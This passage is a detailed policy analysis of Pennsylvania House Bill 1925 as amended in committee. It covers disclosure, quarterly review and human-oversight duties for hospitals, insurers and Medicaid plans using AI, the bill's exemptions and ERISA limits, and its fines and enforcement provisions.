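The sepsis software informs a provider's judgment about treatment, so all of the duties above would apply unless the hospital could claim an exemption. The hospital would have to disclose that it uses AI in clinical decisions. If a doctor examined a patient after an alert and concluded that the patient did not have sepsis, the software could not override the doctor and order antibiotics, and the hospital could not punish the doctor solely for disagreeing. The hospital could still discipline a doctor who ignored the alert without examining the patient, because that doctor would not have exercised any judgment.

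Every quarter, the hospital would have to examine how well the software was working. It would need to know how many sepsis cases the software caught and missed, and how many alerts were false alarms. It should also check whether nurses had begun to dismiss alerts, and whether the software missed more cases among groups such as Black patients or patients with disabilities. If the results were poor, the hospital might change the risk threshold for alerts, retrain its staff or stop using the product. Each year, it would also have to attest to the Department of Health that its use of the software complied with the bill.

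None of these duties would apply to the note-taking tool, because the chapter exempts "scribe applications". The hospital would not have to mention the tool in its notices or review it every quarter. Patients would often learn about it anyway, since Pennsylvania's wiretap law generally requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. Some note-taking products also suggest diagnoses or tests, and the chapter does not settle whether these still count as scribe applications. The better reading is that the exemption covers the transcription but not the medical suggestions, since a vendor could otherwise avoid the law by adding a note-taking feature to a diagnostic tool.

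For the tool that drafts replies, the duties depend on whether the message contains clinical information and whether a person reviews it before the hospital sends it. If a patient asks to move an appointment, the AI's reply needs no disclaimer or contact instructions. If a patient asks whether a new rash could be a side effect of a drug, the reply concerns clinical information, so the hospital must include both if it sends the reply automatically. It can leave them out if a nurse reads, reviews and approves the reply first.

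The draft about the rash may also count as AI used for clinical decision making, because it could influence the nurse's judgment about whether the patient should stop taking the drug. If so, the duties of responsible use would apply even though the message needed no label. The patient might then learn from the hospital's website that the hospital uses AI in clinical decisions, without knowing that AI had drafted this reply.

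### Must a human make every clinical decision?

For hospitals and clinics, the committee's text bars AI from superseding a clinical decision "made by a human health care provider". This does not quite require a human to make the decision, and the bar may not apply if no human has made one. The sponsors, however, presented the bill as a guarantee that a person would make the final decision, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Pennsylvania lawmakers introduce healthcare AI bill* reported that it would require a human decision-maker.

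The committee both strengthened and weakened this sentence. The bill as introduced protected "health care provider clinical decision making", and it defines a health care provider to include a facility as well as a person, so a hospital could have argued that its policy of following the software was the provider's decision. Adding "human" ruled out that argument. But adding "made by" suggests that the rule protects decisions a person has already made and does not require a person to make one.

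This difference could matter for software that works without a clinician. Since 2018, for example, the FDA has allowed the sale of a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. If a clinic sent that result straight to the patient, there would be no human decision for the software to override. The clinic might also argue that it was not using AI for clinical decision making, since the bill defines clinical decision making as a provider's professional judgment. On that argument, removing the clinician would also free the clinic from the general notice and the quarterly reviews, though it would still have to label the message.

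A court might well reject this argument. Pennsylvania's courts presume that the legislature does not intend absurd results, and it would be absurd for a law about human oversight to regulate AI less when no human is involved. A judge could hold that replacing professional judgment with software is the clearest way to supersede it. Licensing laws also limit who may practice medicine, whatever this bill requires. But human oversight is the bill's central promise, and hospitals and patients should not need a lawsuit to learn whether the text requires it.

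The bill's wording could have been clearer. According to a summary of the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), as amended in April, facilities would have to ensure that no clinical decision is based "solely" on the output of decision-support software, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on it. House Bill 1925 already requires a person to review the records before an insurer denies care, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for facilities.

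One argument for the looser wording in hospitals is that some medical devices have to act without waiting for approval, such as an insulin pump that adjusts a patient's dose through the night. A rule that a human must make every clinical decision would need an exception for these devices. The bill could have required human approval for diagnoses and major treatment decisions while letting devices act on their own within limits set by a clinician.

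### The exemption for "validated, static" tools

The chapter exempts "validated, static decision-support tools" but does not define "validated" or "static", so the exemption could be narrow or very broad.

Many medical AI products stop learning before hospitals start using them. Their weights, the numbers that determine how they turn inputs into outputs, then stay fixed until the manufacturer releases an update. These products are static in an ordinary technical sense. If the developer has also tested one, a hospital could claim that it is a validated, static tool that supports decisions. The sepsis software in the example and much of the software that reads medical images might then be exempt from the whole chapter.

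On a narrower reading, "static" refers to tools that apply fixed and known rules, such as a chart that matches drug doses to body weight. The exemption's other items favor this reading, since most are routine tools such as scheduling software and clinical calculators. The bill's purpose also favors it, since the legislature would be unlikely to write detailed rules for clinical AI and then exempt most of it in one sentence. But the exemption lists clinical calculators separately, which suggests that static tools are something more than calculators. Courts also tend to read laws that impose penalties in favor of the person facing the penalty, which supports a broader exemption.

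The narrower reading seems more likely to be right, but a hospital could defend the broad one in good faith. That would be bad for safety, because a model with fixed weights can still become less accurate when a hospital's patients change or its laboratory adopts a new test, and quarterly review is meant to catch such problems. The broad reading would also reward manufacturers for leaving a model unchanged when it needed an update.

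The chapter does not specify who must validate a tool or on which patients. A developer's test at one large city hospital may reveal little about how the software will work in a rural clinic with older patients and different equipment.

The committee did not change the sponsors' original wording here. The Department of Health could clarify it through regulations or guidance, but a clarification by the legislature would be more secure. The legislature could limit the exemption to tools whose rules a clinician can read and check, or state that a model trained on data is not static merely because its weights no longer change.

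### Products the FDA has already reviewed

ATA Action called House Bill 1925 "one of the best state bills" on AI in health care, but it wanted a different exemption, for AI that the FDA or another federal agency has reviewed and cleared. The group's members include makers of digital therapeutics, which are software medical devices that treat patients through a phone, computer or virtual reality headset. It argued that these companies, unlike makers of ordinary health apps, already have to meet federal quality and cybersecurity standards and report harmful events, and that the bill wrongly treated the two alike. It also pointed out that Colorado's AI law had exempted FDA-approved products.

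The committee did not add this exemption. ATA Action had a good point about duplication, especially if the bill forced a manufacturer to make quarterly revisions to a product that the FDA had cleared in a particular form. But its proposal would have exempted these products from the entire chapter. FDA clearance concerns whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use. It does not ensure that a hospital tells patients about the product, keeps checking that it works for them or lets a doctor disagree with its output. Much of the AI that reads medical scans has FDA clearance, so the exemption would have left patients uninformed about one of the most important clinical uses of AI. A better compromise would have exempted cleared products only from the duties that overlap with federal rules.

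### What else providers gained

The May amendment met many of the providers' other requests. HAP had asked for protection of confidential and proprietary information, and the committee dropped the requirement to file details of algorithms and training data. HAP also wanted a unified framework across the health sector. The committee, perhaps in response, directed the Department of Health to consult the two other departments so that their rules would match.

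ATA Action had warned that yearly reports would be hardest on small companies, including those that treat opioid addiction or mental illness, and might lead them to avoid useful AI. It proposed that facilities keep a compliance statement on file and produce it within 30 business days of a request from the department. The committee reduced the statement to an attestation but kept the yearly filing. It largely accepted the group's definition of a vendor and its proposal to make facilities, not vendors, answer to the department.

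The state's Chamber of Business and Industry still objected to the bill after these changes. In the June memo, Riggleman thanked the sponsor for improving it but wrote that it was "not yet where it needs to be", and objected that it would create an AI framework specific to one industry and one state. That objection would apply to any Pennsylvania law on AI in health care, so better definitions or lighter paperwork could not resolve it.

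## What would health insurers and Medicaid plans have to do?

The bill's other two chapters would regulate how insurers and Medicaid plans use AI in utilization review. Proposed Chapter 52 of Title 40, Pennsylvania's insurance statutes, covers private health insurers. Proposed Chapter 41 of Title 67, on public welfare, covers the managed care plans that run Medical Assistance and CHIP. Most importantly, both chapters would require a health care professional to review a patient's records before an insurer or plan refuses, cuts or ends payment for care.

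### Two chapters with nearly the same duties

The original bill, which the Pennsylvania General Assembly printed in October 2025, put both chapters in the insurance title. The committee moved the Medicaid chapter to the public welfare title. This makes sense because the Department of Human Services controls Medicaid plans largely through contracts, and under the committee's text a plan that broke the chapter's rules would also breach its contract.

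The private insurance chapter applies to policies that people buy for themselves and to those that employers buy from an insurer for their workers. Many people who buy their own policies use Pennie, the state's health insurance marketplace, which had 417,000 enrollees in September 2026, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Health*. Another 202,000 had left over the previous nine months, after Congress did not renew extra federal subsidies. The committee also added dental and vision policies that use a network of providers to the chapter.

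Medical Assistance, Pennsylvania's Medicaid program, covers roughly three million people, most of them through managed care plans. The bill's Medicaid chapter binds only those plans, not the state, which pays doctors and hospitals directly for the remaining patients and decides which requests for their care to approve.

Insurers and Medicaid plans would have many of the same duties as hospitals and clinics. They would need written AI policies, a governance structure and a yearly compliance statement. They could not use AI that discriminates unlawfully or creates foreseeable, material risks of harm, and they would face the same limits on using patients' data.

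The wording of the three chapters differs in a few places. The chapter on facilities forbids discrimination by training data as well as by the AI, while the committee removed training data from the other two chapters. This probably matters little, since biased data harms patients only through what the software does with it. Elsewhere in the bill, the wording could be read as requiring organizations to change their AI every quarter. The Medicaid chapter avoids this by requiring a plan's AI to be "reviewed at least quarterly and revised", and the drafters could have used that word order in all three chapters.

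### What members and doctors would be told

An insurer or plan would have to tell its members and the doctors and hospitals in its network if it uses or will use AI in utilization review. It would also have to post this information on its website. The Insurance Department or the Department of Human Services would decide how often members receive the notice and what form it takes.

Telling doctors that software screens their requests may be more useful than telling patients. A doctor's office that knows this has a reason to make the relevant facts easy to find, and to ask to speak with a human reviewer when a request fails.

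The notice would describe how the insurer uses AI in general. A denial letter would not have to mention AI or what the software had recommended, so the patient would still not know whether AI had contributed to the decision.

These chapters also lack the rule that makes hospitals label some AI-generated messages. An insurer could use AI to write a denial letter, or have a chatbot discuss the denial with the patient, and neither chapter would require a label. The omission is strange, because a patient who has just been denied coverage for a treatment has at least as much reason to want to talk to a human as a patient reading a test result.

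### What the software would have to consider

When an insurer uses AI to review a member's care, the AI would have to evaluate the member's medical history, the circumstances the requesting provider describes, and other relevant information in the medical record. It could not base its output solely on a "group data set". The bill does not define this term, but it presumably means data about other patients.

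The committee changed both rules. The introduced version required the AI to "base a determination" on the individual's information, while the committee's version requires it only to "evaluate" that information. The change is partly a correction, since the AI is not supposed to make the determination. But the new wording is also weaker, because a program could evaluate a fact and then give it almost no weight.

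By contrast, the committee extended the rule on group data from determinations alone to any output. The rule would therefore apply to a prediction or score that a human reviewer sees before making the decision.

Even so, the rule would rarely stop an insurer from using a tool, because it applies only to tools that rely "solely" on group data. Almost any prediction about a patient also uses a few facts about that patient. Software that estimates the length of a nursing home stay from the patient's age, diagnosis and ability to walk does not rely solely on group data, though it may miss why a particular patient needs a longer stay than most.

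The duty to evaluate the individual's record is much more demanding. A program that only compares a procedure code with a diagnosis code does not evaluate anyone's medical history. If such a program counts as AI, the duty, read literally, would bar insurers from using it in utilization review, even to approve care quickly, unless the chapter's exemption applies.

### Human review before a denial

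The human-review rule applies before an insurer or plan denies, reduces or terminates benefits for a health care service, and again before it upholds such a decision. A health care provider acting for the insurer or plan would have to review the patient's individual clinical records and other relevant information, document that review, and then exercise judgment independent of any AI recommendation.

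Pennsylvania already requires a physician to make most denials on medical grounds. The bill would also specify what the reviewer has to do before denying a request. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files, as ProPublica reported Cigna's doctors did with PxDx, would break the rule. Glancing at each file for ten seconds might be enough to comply, because the committee's text sets no minimum for the review and does not specify what the documentation must contain.

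The rule would apply before any decision to deny benefits, even if the insurer did not use AI, whereas the duties of responsible use apply only when an insurer uses an AI model or system. An insurer whose denial began with a simple lookup table therefore could not avoid the rule by arguing that its software is not AI. The insurer might reply that the chapter's heading refers to AI, but under Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes, a heading can help explain the text but does not control it.

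The bill is less clear about who has to read the records. The text requires a review by "a health care provider who participates in utilization review", and nurses are health care providers. A nurse could therefore read the file, and a doctor could sign the denial after reading only the nurse's summary. The better interpretation is that whoever makes the decision must also review the records, since the provider's judgment has to be based on that review. But the lawsuits against insurers are about this step, so the bill should have been explicit.

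Partial approvals are another weak point. Suppose a doctor asks for 20 days of rehabilitation and the software approves 12. The insurer has arguably denied eight days of care, but it could call the decision an approval and skip the human review. Federal rules for Medicaid managed care already require a person with appropriate expertise to make any decision to authorize less care than the provider requested. Using the same words in the private insurance chapter would extend that requirement to private insurers.

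The committee also barred insurers and plans from penalizing a reviewer solely for refusing to issue an AI-generated denial or for overturning one. (The Medicaid chapter protects "independent judging", evidently a slip for "judgment".) The protection doesn't cover a reviewer who rejects a request that the software would have approved, presumably because the drafters thought insurers had little reason to punish that.

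The word "solely" weakens this protection, as it does the similar one for hospital staff. For example, an insurer could penalize reviewers for missing a daily quota of cases that they can easily meet only by agreeing with the software.

### One request, approved and then denied

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI for a patient with back pain. The insurer covers the scan only after six weeks of physical therapy, which the patient has completed.

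In the first version of this story, the doctor's office attaches the therapist's notes as a clear electronic document. The software finds the dates of the therapy sessions, compares them with the insurer's criteria and approves the scan within seconds. Nobody at the insurer reads the file, and the bill would not require anyone to.

In the second version, the notes arrive as a blurry fax. The software cannot find any record of therapy and recommends a denial. Before the insurer could send that denial to the patient, a reviewer would have to open the records, and a careful one would find the fax and approve the scan. The insurer could not penalize the reviewer solely for overruling the software.

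But the reviewer might also miss the fax, or trust the software's conclusion and not look for it. The insurer could then deny the scan, with a documented review and the written clinical reasons that existing law requires. If the patient appealed, a provider would have to review the records again before the insurer could uphold the denial, which would give the insurer another chance to find the notes. The patient would also learn from the written reasons that therapy was the problem, and the doctor could send a better copy.

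The human-review rule covers only decisions against the patient. Recamara (2025), in *Pennsylvania bill seeks safeguards on AI use in insurance and healthcare*, described the introduced bill as requiring a human reviewer to make final determinations on claims and coverage. That is roughly right for denials, but neither the introduced version nor the committee's version requires a human to make approvals.

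There are good reasons for this difference. A mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can deprive the patient of treatment. Requiring a person to read every file would also delay care that nobody disputes. And if denying a request takes more of a professional's time than approving one, insurers have a small extra incentive to approve borderline cases.

### Would insurers have to disclose automated approvals?

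Neither chapter applies to AI used for administrative tasks, scheduling or other purposes "not pertaining to" a decision to deny, reduce or terminate benefits. Software that can only approve a request or pass it to a human reviewer seems to qualify for this exemption, since it never denies anything. If it does, the whole chapter would not apply to it, including the duty to tell members about the AI as well as the human-review rule, which would not have covered approvals anyway.

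An insurer that used AI only for approvals would then not have to disclose it. One that also used AI to recommend denials would still have to disclose that it uses AI in utilization review, but this general notice would not have to explain which decisions the AI affects.

The argument against exempting approval software is that it also influences denials, because the requests it doesn't approve go to a human reviewer and are the only ones the insurer might deny. The phrase "pertaining to" is broad and could easily cover this sorting. The disclosure duty also applies to AI in "the utilization review process", which includes approvals.

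Exempting this software could have unfair results even if the software never denied a request. Suppose it immediately approves most requests from large hospitals but sends those from small rural clinics to a reviewer, because the clinics' records are harder for the software to process. Rural patients would wait longer for the same care. Under the exemption, the insurer would not have to check for this disparity in a quarterly review.

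Reading the exemption narrowly would also cause problems. The approval software would have to evaluate the patient's medical history and circumstances before approving a scan, even when two codes were enough to justify it. Insurers might then send more requests to human reviewers, which would slow approvals without helping anyone. The legislature could avoid both problems by applying the disclosure and quarterly review duties to all AI in utilization review, but requiring an evaluation of the full record only when the AI's output could support a denial.

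### Self-insured employers and ERISA

The private insurance chapter would not bind self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims instead of an insurer. More than six in ten U.S. workers with employer health coverage are in such plans. Many of them do not know it, because their employer hires an insurance company to process claims and that company's name is on their card. Two people with cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights, depending on who pays their claims.

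The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Congress wanted an employer with workers in many states to be able to run one plan under one set of rules. ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, so Pennsylvania can set rules for an insurer that sells a policy to an employer. But ERISA also forbids states to treat an employer's plan as an insurance company in order to use that exemption. If the employer pays the claims itself, the state has no insurance policy to regulate.

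The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990). A Pennsylvania law barred health plans from taking repayment out of a member's car accident settlement, and the Court held that the state could not apply it to FMC's self-insured plan. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Court held that Vermont could not make self-insured plans report claims data to the state. A Pennsylvania law that required these plans to file yearly AI compliance statements would probably fail for similar reasons.

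The committee responded with a sentence that lets self-insured plans subject to ERISA "opt into the requirements of this chapter". The sentence does not specify how a plan would opt in, whether it could later withdraw, or whether the Insurance Department could penalize a plan that opted in and then broke the rules. An employer that wanted human review of denials could get much the same result by requiring it in the contract with its claims processor. Few employers seem likely to volunteer for state oversight, though a union might ask for it in contract negotiations.

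Some self-insured plans would probably benefit from the bill anyway, because an insurance company that processes claims for both kinds of plans may find it simpler to train its reviewers once and review every denial the same way. It would have no legal duty to do so, and an employer could ask for a cheaper process.

The opt-in also leaves out self-insured plans that are not subject to ERISA. ERISA exempts government plans, such as those for state workers and public school employees, and most church plans. A school district that pays its own claims is not an insurer, so the chapter probably would not cover its plan either, even though ERISA would not stop Pennsylvania from regulating how that plan uses AI.

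### Medicare and the excluded policies

Pennsylvania could not enforce the chapter against Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides state rules for them, except those on licensing and solvency. The committee's text does not mention Medicare Advantage, though its definition of a health insurance policy, taken alone, might seem to include these plans, since they provide medical coverage and private insurers run them. More than a million Pennsylvanians have Medicare Advantage plans, including members of the UnitedHealth plans at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit.

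Federal Medicare rules give these members some protection. A plan must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial for lack of medical necessity before the plan issues it. Still, the bill's disclosure rules would not cover this large group of older patients, although disputes over their nursing home care did much to draw attention to AI in coverage decisions.

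The Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text expressly excludes Medicare supplement policies, which help pay the costs that traditional Medicare leaves to the patient. This exclusion is easy to justify because Medicare usually decides whether to cover the care, so the private insurer has little medical judgment to make.

The bill also excludes policies that pay a fixed amount for each day in the hospital and coverage under TRICARE, the federal program for military families. It excludes long-term care, disability and workers' compensation insurance too, and these exclusions are harder to defend. A long-term care insurer may have to judge whether a person can still bathe and dress without help, and a workers' compensation insurer may have to judge whether an injured worker needs surgery. Software could influence either decision much as it influences an ordinary health insurer's. Different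 statutes govern these kinds of insurance, which may explain why the drafters left them out of this bill.

### The insurers' arguments

America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' national trade group, would prefer a federal framework for AI. According to Recamara, AHIP argues that a single framework would protect patients consistently across the country and reduce insurers' administrative and compliance costs. The gaps in House Bill 1925 support part of this argument, because only federal law can impose the same rules on an individual policy, a self-insured employer plan and a Medicare Advantage plan. That is a reason for Congress to act, but a weaker reason for Pennsylvania to wait, since waiting would leave people with state-regulated insurance without the new safeguards and would not help anyone else.

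AHIP also called for a "high-level, risk-based" approach that leaves room for AI to change and protects intellectual property by limiting unnecessary disclosures. The bill as introduced required detailed filings, which was far from what AHIP wanted. The committee's switch to a simple attestation and its confidentiality rule addressed most of this concern, though AHIP's position may or may not have been the reason.

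The human-review rule seems to have been less of an obstacle. In comments on a similar Vermont bill, AHIP (2026) acknowledged the bill's requirement that a human take part in reviews of medical necessity and welcomed the committee's recognition that AI can be useful in utilization review, before asking for changes. That acknowledgment does not amount to support, but it would have been hard for AHIP to call human involvement unworkable when insurers say that their professionals already make these decisions.

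Pennsylvania insurers have limited grounds to object to the cost of human review. If a professional already reads the records before each denial, as the insurance commissioner expects, the main new expense would be documenting the review. The rule would be expensive mainly for insurers whose reviewers now sign denials without reading the records.

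## How would the rules be enforced?

The three departments would depend mostly on hospitals, insurers and Medicaid plans to report on themselves. Each organization would file a yearly compliance statement and keep records of its AI use, and a department that suspected a problem could ask for evidence. If it found a violation, it could fine the organization, require a plan to fix the problem or go to court. The attorney general could also sue.

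### What the yearly statement would reveal

Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text, a hospital might need only one sentence to attest that it complies with the section on responsible use. The Department of Health would design the form and could try to require hospitals to list their AI products on it. But the committee deleted similar requirements, so a hospital could argue that the department had no authority to restore them.

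Insurers and Medicaid plans would make a similar attestation. An insurer would attest that its AI does not supersede its reviewers' decisions. The attestation would not cover the rule that a professional must review a patient's records before a denial, because that rule is in a separate section. The committee did let the departments demand evidence about record review, but citing that section in the attestation would have made every insurer address the subject without being asked.

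Organizations that use no AI, or that consider their software exempt, would file nothing. If a hospital filed no statement, the department could not tell whether it had no clinical AI, had decided that its sepsis software was a "validated, static" tool, or had ignored the law. A short filing from every hospital, including those claiming an exemption, would have shown the department how hospitals were interpreting the exemption.

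Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to mislead a public official with a written statement that the writer does not believe, so whoever signs a compliance statement has a reason to check first that it is true. But some duties, such as applying AI "fairly and equitably", are so vague that a signer could sincerely believe the organization complied after checking very little.

The bill's original printing required much more, some of which would have been hard to supply. It required a "logic or decision tree" for each algorithm, but many medical AI products are neural networks, which calculate their results from millions of numbers and have no decision tree that a regulator could read. A hospital that buys such a product may also not know what data the developer trained it on.

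The committee removed the difficult items, but it also removed two that would have been useful and easy to provide: a summary of what each system does and a description of how the organization oversees it. Hospitals would need most of this information anyway for their written policies and quarterly reviews. If one hospital discovered a fault in a product, the department could have used the summaries to find other hospitals that used it.

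The yearly public reports would have described how widely organizations used AI, what they used it for, and what the departments recommended. The departments would have had to combine the information and remove names, so the reports would not have identified individual hospitals or insurers. Under the committee's text, which lacks these reports, legislators would have no regular source of evidence about whether the law was working.

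### Records and requests for evidence

The introduced bill let each department decide how long organizations must keep their AI records. The committee added a minimum of five years, which is longer than the two years patients in Pennsylvania generally have to sue over an injury. But the text does not specify which records to keep. A hospital might save its quarterly reviews but delete the individual alerts and doctors' responses, which an investigator would need to work out what had happened to a patient. The departments could prevent this by listing the required records in their retention policies.

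Each department could request any evidence it needed to ensure compliance. The committee added that the department "shall ensure compliance", which made these requests part of a duty rather than an option. It also expressly empowered the Insurance Department and the Department of Human Services to investigate potential violations. The Department of Health's chapter doesn't expressly grant that power, perhaps by mistake. No chapter sets a deadline for answering a request or expressly requires an answer, though a court would probably infer a duty to answer.

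A department would usually need some reason to ask. Patients would have little evidence of a violation, since they cannot learn how well AI works from a general notice about it. Nurses, doctors and insurers' reviewers are better placed to notice violations, but the bill protects them for disagreeing with AI, not for reporting an employer to the state. Other laws protect some who do report. The bill does not require anyone to report harmful AI errors. Hospitals already have to report serious patient safety events to the state under a 2002 law, so the legislature could have asked them to note in those reports whether AI had contributed.

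Information a department collected through these requests would be exempt from the state's Right-to-Know Law, which gives the public access to government records. A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that a hospital may be more candid about its software's failures if competitors and reporters cannot read what it submits. However, the Right-to-Know Law already exempts trade secrets and records of agencies' noncriminal investigations, so much of this information might have stayed secret anyway.

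The compliance statements are probably not confidential, because the confidentiality clause covers documents that organizations submit under the oversight section, and they submit the statements under a different section. A reporter could request the statements and learn which hospitals acknowledge using AI in clinical decisions, but little else. The insurance chapter's version of the clause is defective because it protects documents submitted under "this subsection", which is the confidentiality clause itself, and organizations don't submit anything under that clause. A court would probably read it as covering the whole section.

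### Who would answer for purchased software?

Hospitals and insurers buy much of their AI from vendors, who often know the systems better than the buyers do. The introduced bill made vendors "subject to this chapter" but did not specify what they had to do. Most of its duties applied to facilities and insurers by name, and the departments would have had to define the vendors' duties in regulations or guidance.

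The committee made the buyer responsible rather than the vendor. A department could not fine a vendor for selling a faulty tool, because the bill would give vendors no duties to the state.

The hospital chooses the software and sees how it performs on its own patients, so it makes sense to hold the hospital responsible for using it properly. But the hospital can learn how the developer tested the software only if the developer agrees to tell it. A large hospital system can insist on that disclosure in a contract. A two-dentist practice probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and may then have to choose between giving up the software and attesting to things it cannot check.

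Holding only the buyers responsible would also be inefficient when a bad update affects many hospitals, because the department would have to pursue each one separately. The legislature could have kept a narrower duty for vendors, such as sharing test results with customers and warning them about known faults.

Another weakness is that the ban on penalizing reviewers who overturn AI-generated denials applies to insurers, but insurers also hire outside companies to conduct utilization review. If one of these contractors cut a reviewer's pay for overturning a denial, the insurer could say that it had not penalized anyone. The insurer's duty to ensure compliance should cover this when the contractor also supplies the AI, but extending the ban to contractors would be safer.

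### How large could the fines be?

The committee's text bases the maximum fine on how blameworthy the violation is. The maximum is $10,000 for a knowing or willful violation and $5,000 for a negligent one. For a first negligent violation by an organization that had tried in good faith to comply, the maximum is $1,000, and the department could require a correction plan instead of a fine. An organization that broke a rule despite taking reasonable care would not be fined. The bill as introduced allowed a fine of up to $5,000 for any violation.

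Each failure to disclose would count as a separate violation, but a department could not fine one entity more than $250,000 in a calendar year. At the maximum rates, an organization would reach that cap after 25 willful violations, 50 negligent ones or 250 violations at the $1,000 good-faith rate. The last figure assumes the department would treat every failure caused by one mistake as part of the same first violation. If only the first missing notice qualified for the good-faith rate and the rest cost $5,000 each, the organization would reach the cap at the 51st violation.

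The bill does not define an "instance of nondisclosure". If it means one patient who did not receive a notice, a busy clinic could reach the cap in a day and would owe no further departmental fines for violations that year. A clinic that negligently left 1,000 patients uninformed would pay at most $250 per patient, and one that left 10,000 uninformed would pay at most $25 per patient.

The introduced bill capped fines at $500,000 a year for each facility or insurer, which would have taken 100 violations at $5,000 each to reach. The committee doubled the maximum fine for a willful violation but halved the annual cap. This makes the bill tougher on an organization that deliberately breaks the rules a few times and more lenient on one that breaks them constantly.

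The limit on fines also depends on what counts as an "entity". UPMC, a hospital system and insurer based in Pittsburgh, has more than 40 hospitals. If each hospital were a separate entity, the Department of Health could fine 40 of them a total of $10 million in a year. If the whole system were one entity, the limit would be $250,000. The bill as introduced avoided most of this uncertainty by applying its limit to each facility.

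UPMC had revenue of about $30 billion in 2024, so it takes in $250,000 in less than five minutes. Revenue is not profit, but a fine of that size would hardly affect the budget of a system this large. An insurer could save more by breaking the rules than it would pay in fines. If a day in a nursing home costs $400, an insurer that wrongly refused 625 days of care would save $250,000.

The same fine could close a small dental practice. When setting a fine, the departments would have to consider the organization's size, finances, past compliance and good faith, as well as the seriousness of the violation and any harm to patients. They could therefore fine a dentist less, but they could not fine a hospital system more than the cap. A cap based on revenue would have worked better for both.

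### Correction plans, court orders and enrollment freezes

A department could require an organization to follow a department-approved correction plan. If a hospital's staff ignored its sepsis alerts, for example, the plan might require new training and a different alert threshold. The bill as introduced let the departments impose these plans only in place of fines, but the committee's version allows both. Patients and members could see a plan on request, but the organization would not have to tell them one existed.

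The departments could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop an activity that violates the bill. This would be the best tool against a dangerous system that a hospital refused to turn off, because a fine would not make the system safer.

The Insurance Department and the Department of Human Services could temporarily stop an insurer or Medicaid plan from enrolling new members. This would hurt a large insurer far more than a fine. If each member brings in $600 a month, losing 35 new members for a year would reduce revenue by about the amount of the maximum fine. The bill does not limit how long an enrollment freeze can last or reserve it for serious violations. The departments might hesitate to use such a severe penalty, especially in Medicaid, where it would leave new patients with fewer plans.

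The Department of Human Services could also use its own regulations to enforce its contract with a Medicaid plan that broke the rules. Organizations could appeal penalties to Commonwealth Court, which hears most appeals of state agency decisions.

### The attorney general and the Chamber's objection

The committee also made every violation an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law, and said that only the attorney general can sue on that basis. The bill as introduced had no such provision for hospitals. For insurers and Medicaid plans, it relied on the Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which the Insurance Department enforces.

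This change could matter more than the cut in the cap on fines. Under the consumer protection law, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each willful violation, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older, and can order a company to repay consumers' losses. The bill's $250,000 cap applies only to the departments' fines. If a hospital willfully failed to notify 1,000 patients over 60, the attorney general could in theory seek $3 million. The clause would also extend the law's reach, since Pennsylvania courts have generally held that it does not cover medical care itself.

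The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed this arrangement. In the June memo, Riggleman objected that combining departmental oversight with the consumer protection law would expose employers to "overlapping enforcement" and "duplicative penalties". The bill's text supports much of this objection. A hospital that failed to notify its patients could face both a fine from the Department of Health and a lawsuit from the attorney general over the same missing notices. The bill expressly adds its penalties to those under other laws, and it does not require either agency to consider penalties the other has already imposed.

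An organization such as UPMC, which runs hospitals, sells insurance and operates a Medicaid plan, could answer to all three departments as well as the attorney general. But the departments would mostly punish different conduct, such as a hospital's failure to disclose its software or an insurer's failure to read records. The company would answer to several departments because it is in three regulated businesses, and it is hard to see why it should face less oversight for combining them.

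Overlapping enforcement also helps when a department lacks the staff or the will to act. The legislature could address the fair part of the Chamber's complaint by subtracting any fine paid to one agency from later penalties for the same violation.

The Chamber had already won a larger concession over who could sue. In a memo dated 4 May, the day before the committee vote, Riggleman also warned of private lawsuits and treble damages, which are awards of up to three times a consumer's loss. Neither appears in the June memo, presumably because the committee's text allows only the attorney general to sue under the consumer protection law. The introduced bill did not mention that law, so Riggleman was probably responding to a draft amendment in May. The draft may have been A02691, an amendment listed on LegiScan that the committee did not vote on before adopting A03160.

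### What could an injured patient do?

The bill gives patients no new right to compensation. The fines would go to the state, and a patient could not use the consumer protection law to sue over a violation of the bill. The attorney general could seek repayment of money patients had lost, but would decide whether to bring a case.

A patient harmed by a clinical error could still sue the doctor or hospital for malpractice. The bill might help the patient's case, because a court could treat a missed quarterly review as evidence of negligence if the review would have revealed the fault. The patient would have to prove that the failure caused the injury, which could be difficult without the software's records. The Right-to-Know exemption would not stop a court from ordering the hospital to produce its own copies.

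The committee's text does not cancel a denial when the insurer skips the required human review, so the patient would still have to use the existing appeals process. The Insurance Department could fine the insurer $10,000 while the patient waited for treatment. If the legislature made such a denial invalid until a professional had reviewed the records, the patient would benefit directly and insurers would have a stronger reason to comply.

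Patients can sue their insurer in some cases. Pennsylvania lets policyholders seek punitive damages from insurers that act in bad faith, which could help someone who bought an individual policy. Most people with coverage through a private employer cannot use that law, even if the employer bought the policy from an insurer, because ERISA generally limits them to recovering the benefit itself. An insurer may therefore lose little by denying their claims and paying only if they win.

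Private lawsuits would have let patients act when the state did not, but the bill was a poor fit for treble damages because many of its duties are vague and a missing notice may cause no loss. A right to sue limited to patients whose insurer denied care without reviewing their records would have covered the clearest violation without exposing every dentist to a lawsuit over a website notice.

### Could the departments do the work?

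The committee's text gives the departments new duties but no money, and it sets no filing fee for organizations. LegiScan lists no fiscal note for the bill, the cost estimate that normally accompanies a bill through the Appropriations Committee.

The Insurance Department is in the best position to enforce the rules because it oversees a limited number of health insurers and already examines their conduct. Its 2024 notice told insurers what AI records it might request. The Department of Human Services likewise deals with a small number of Medicaid plans and has continuing contact with them through their contracts.

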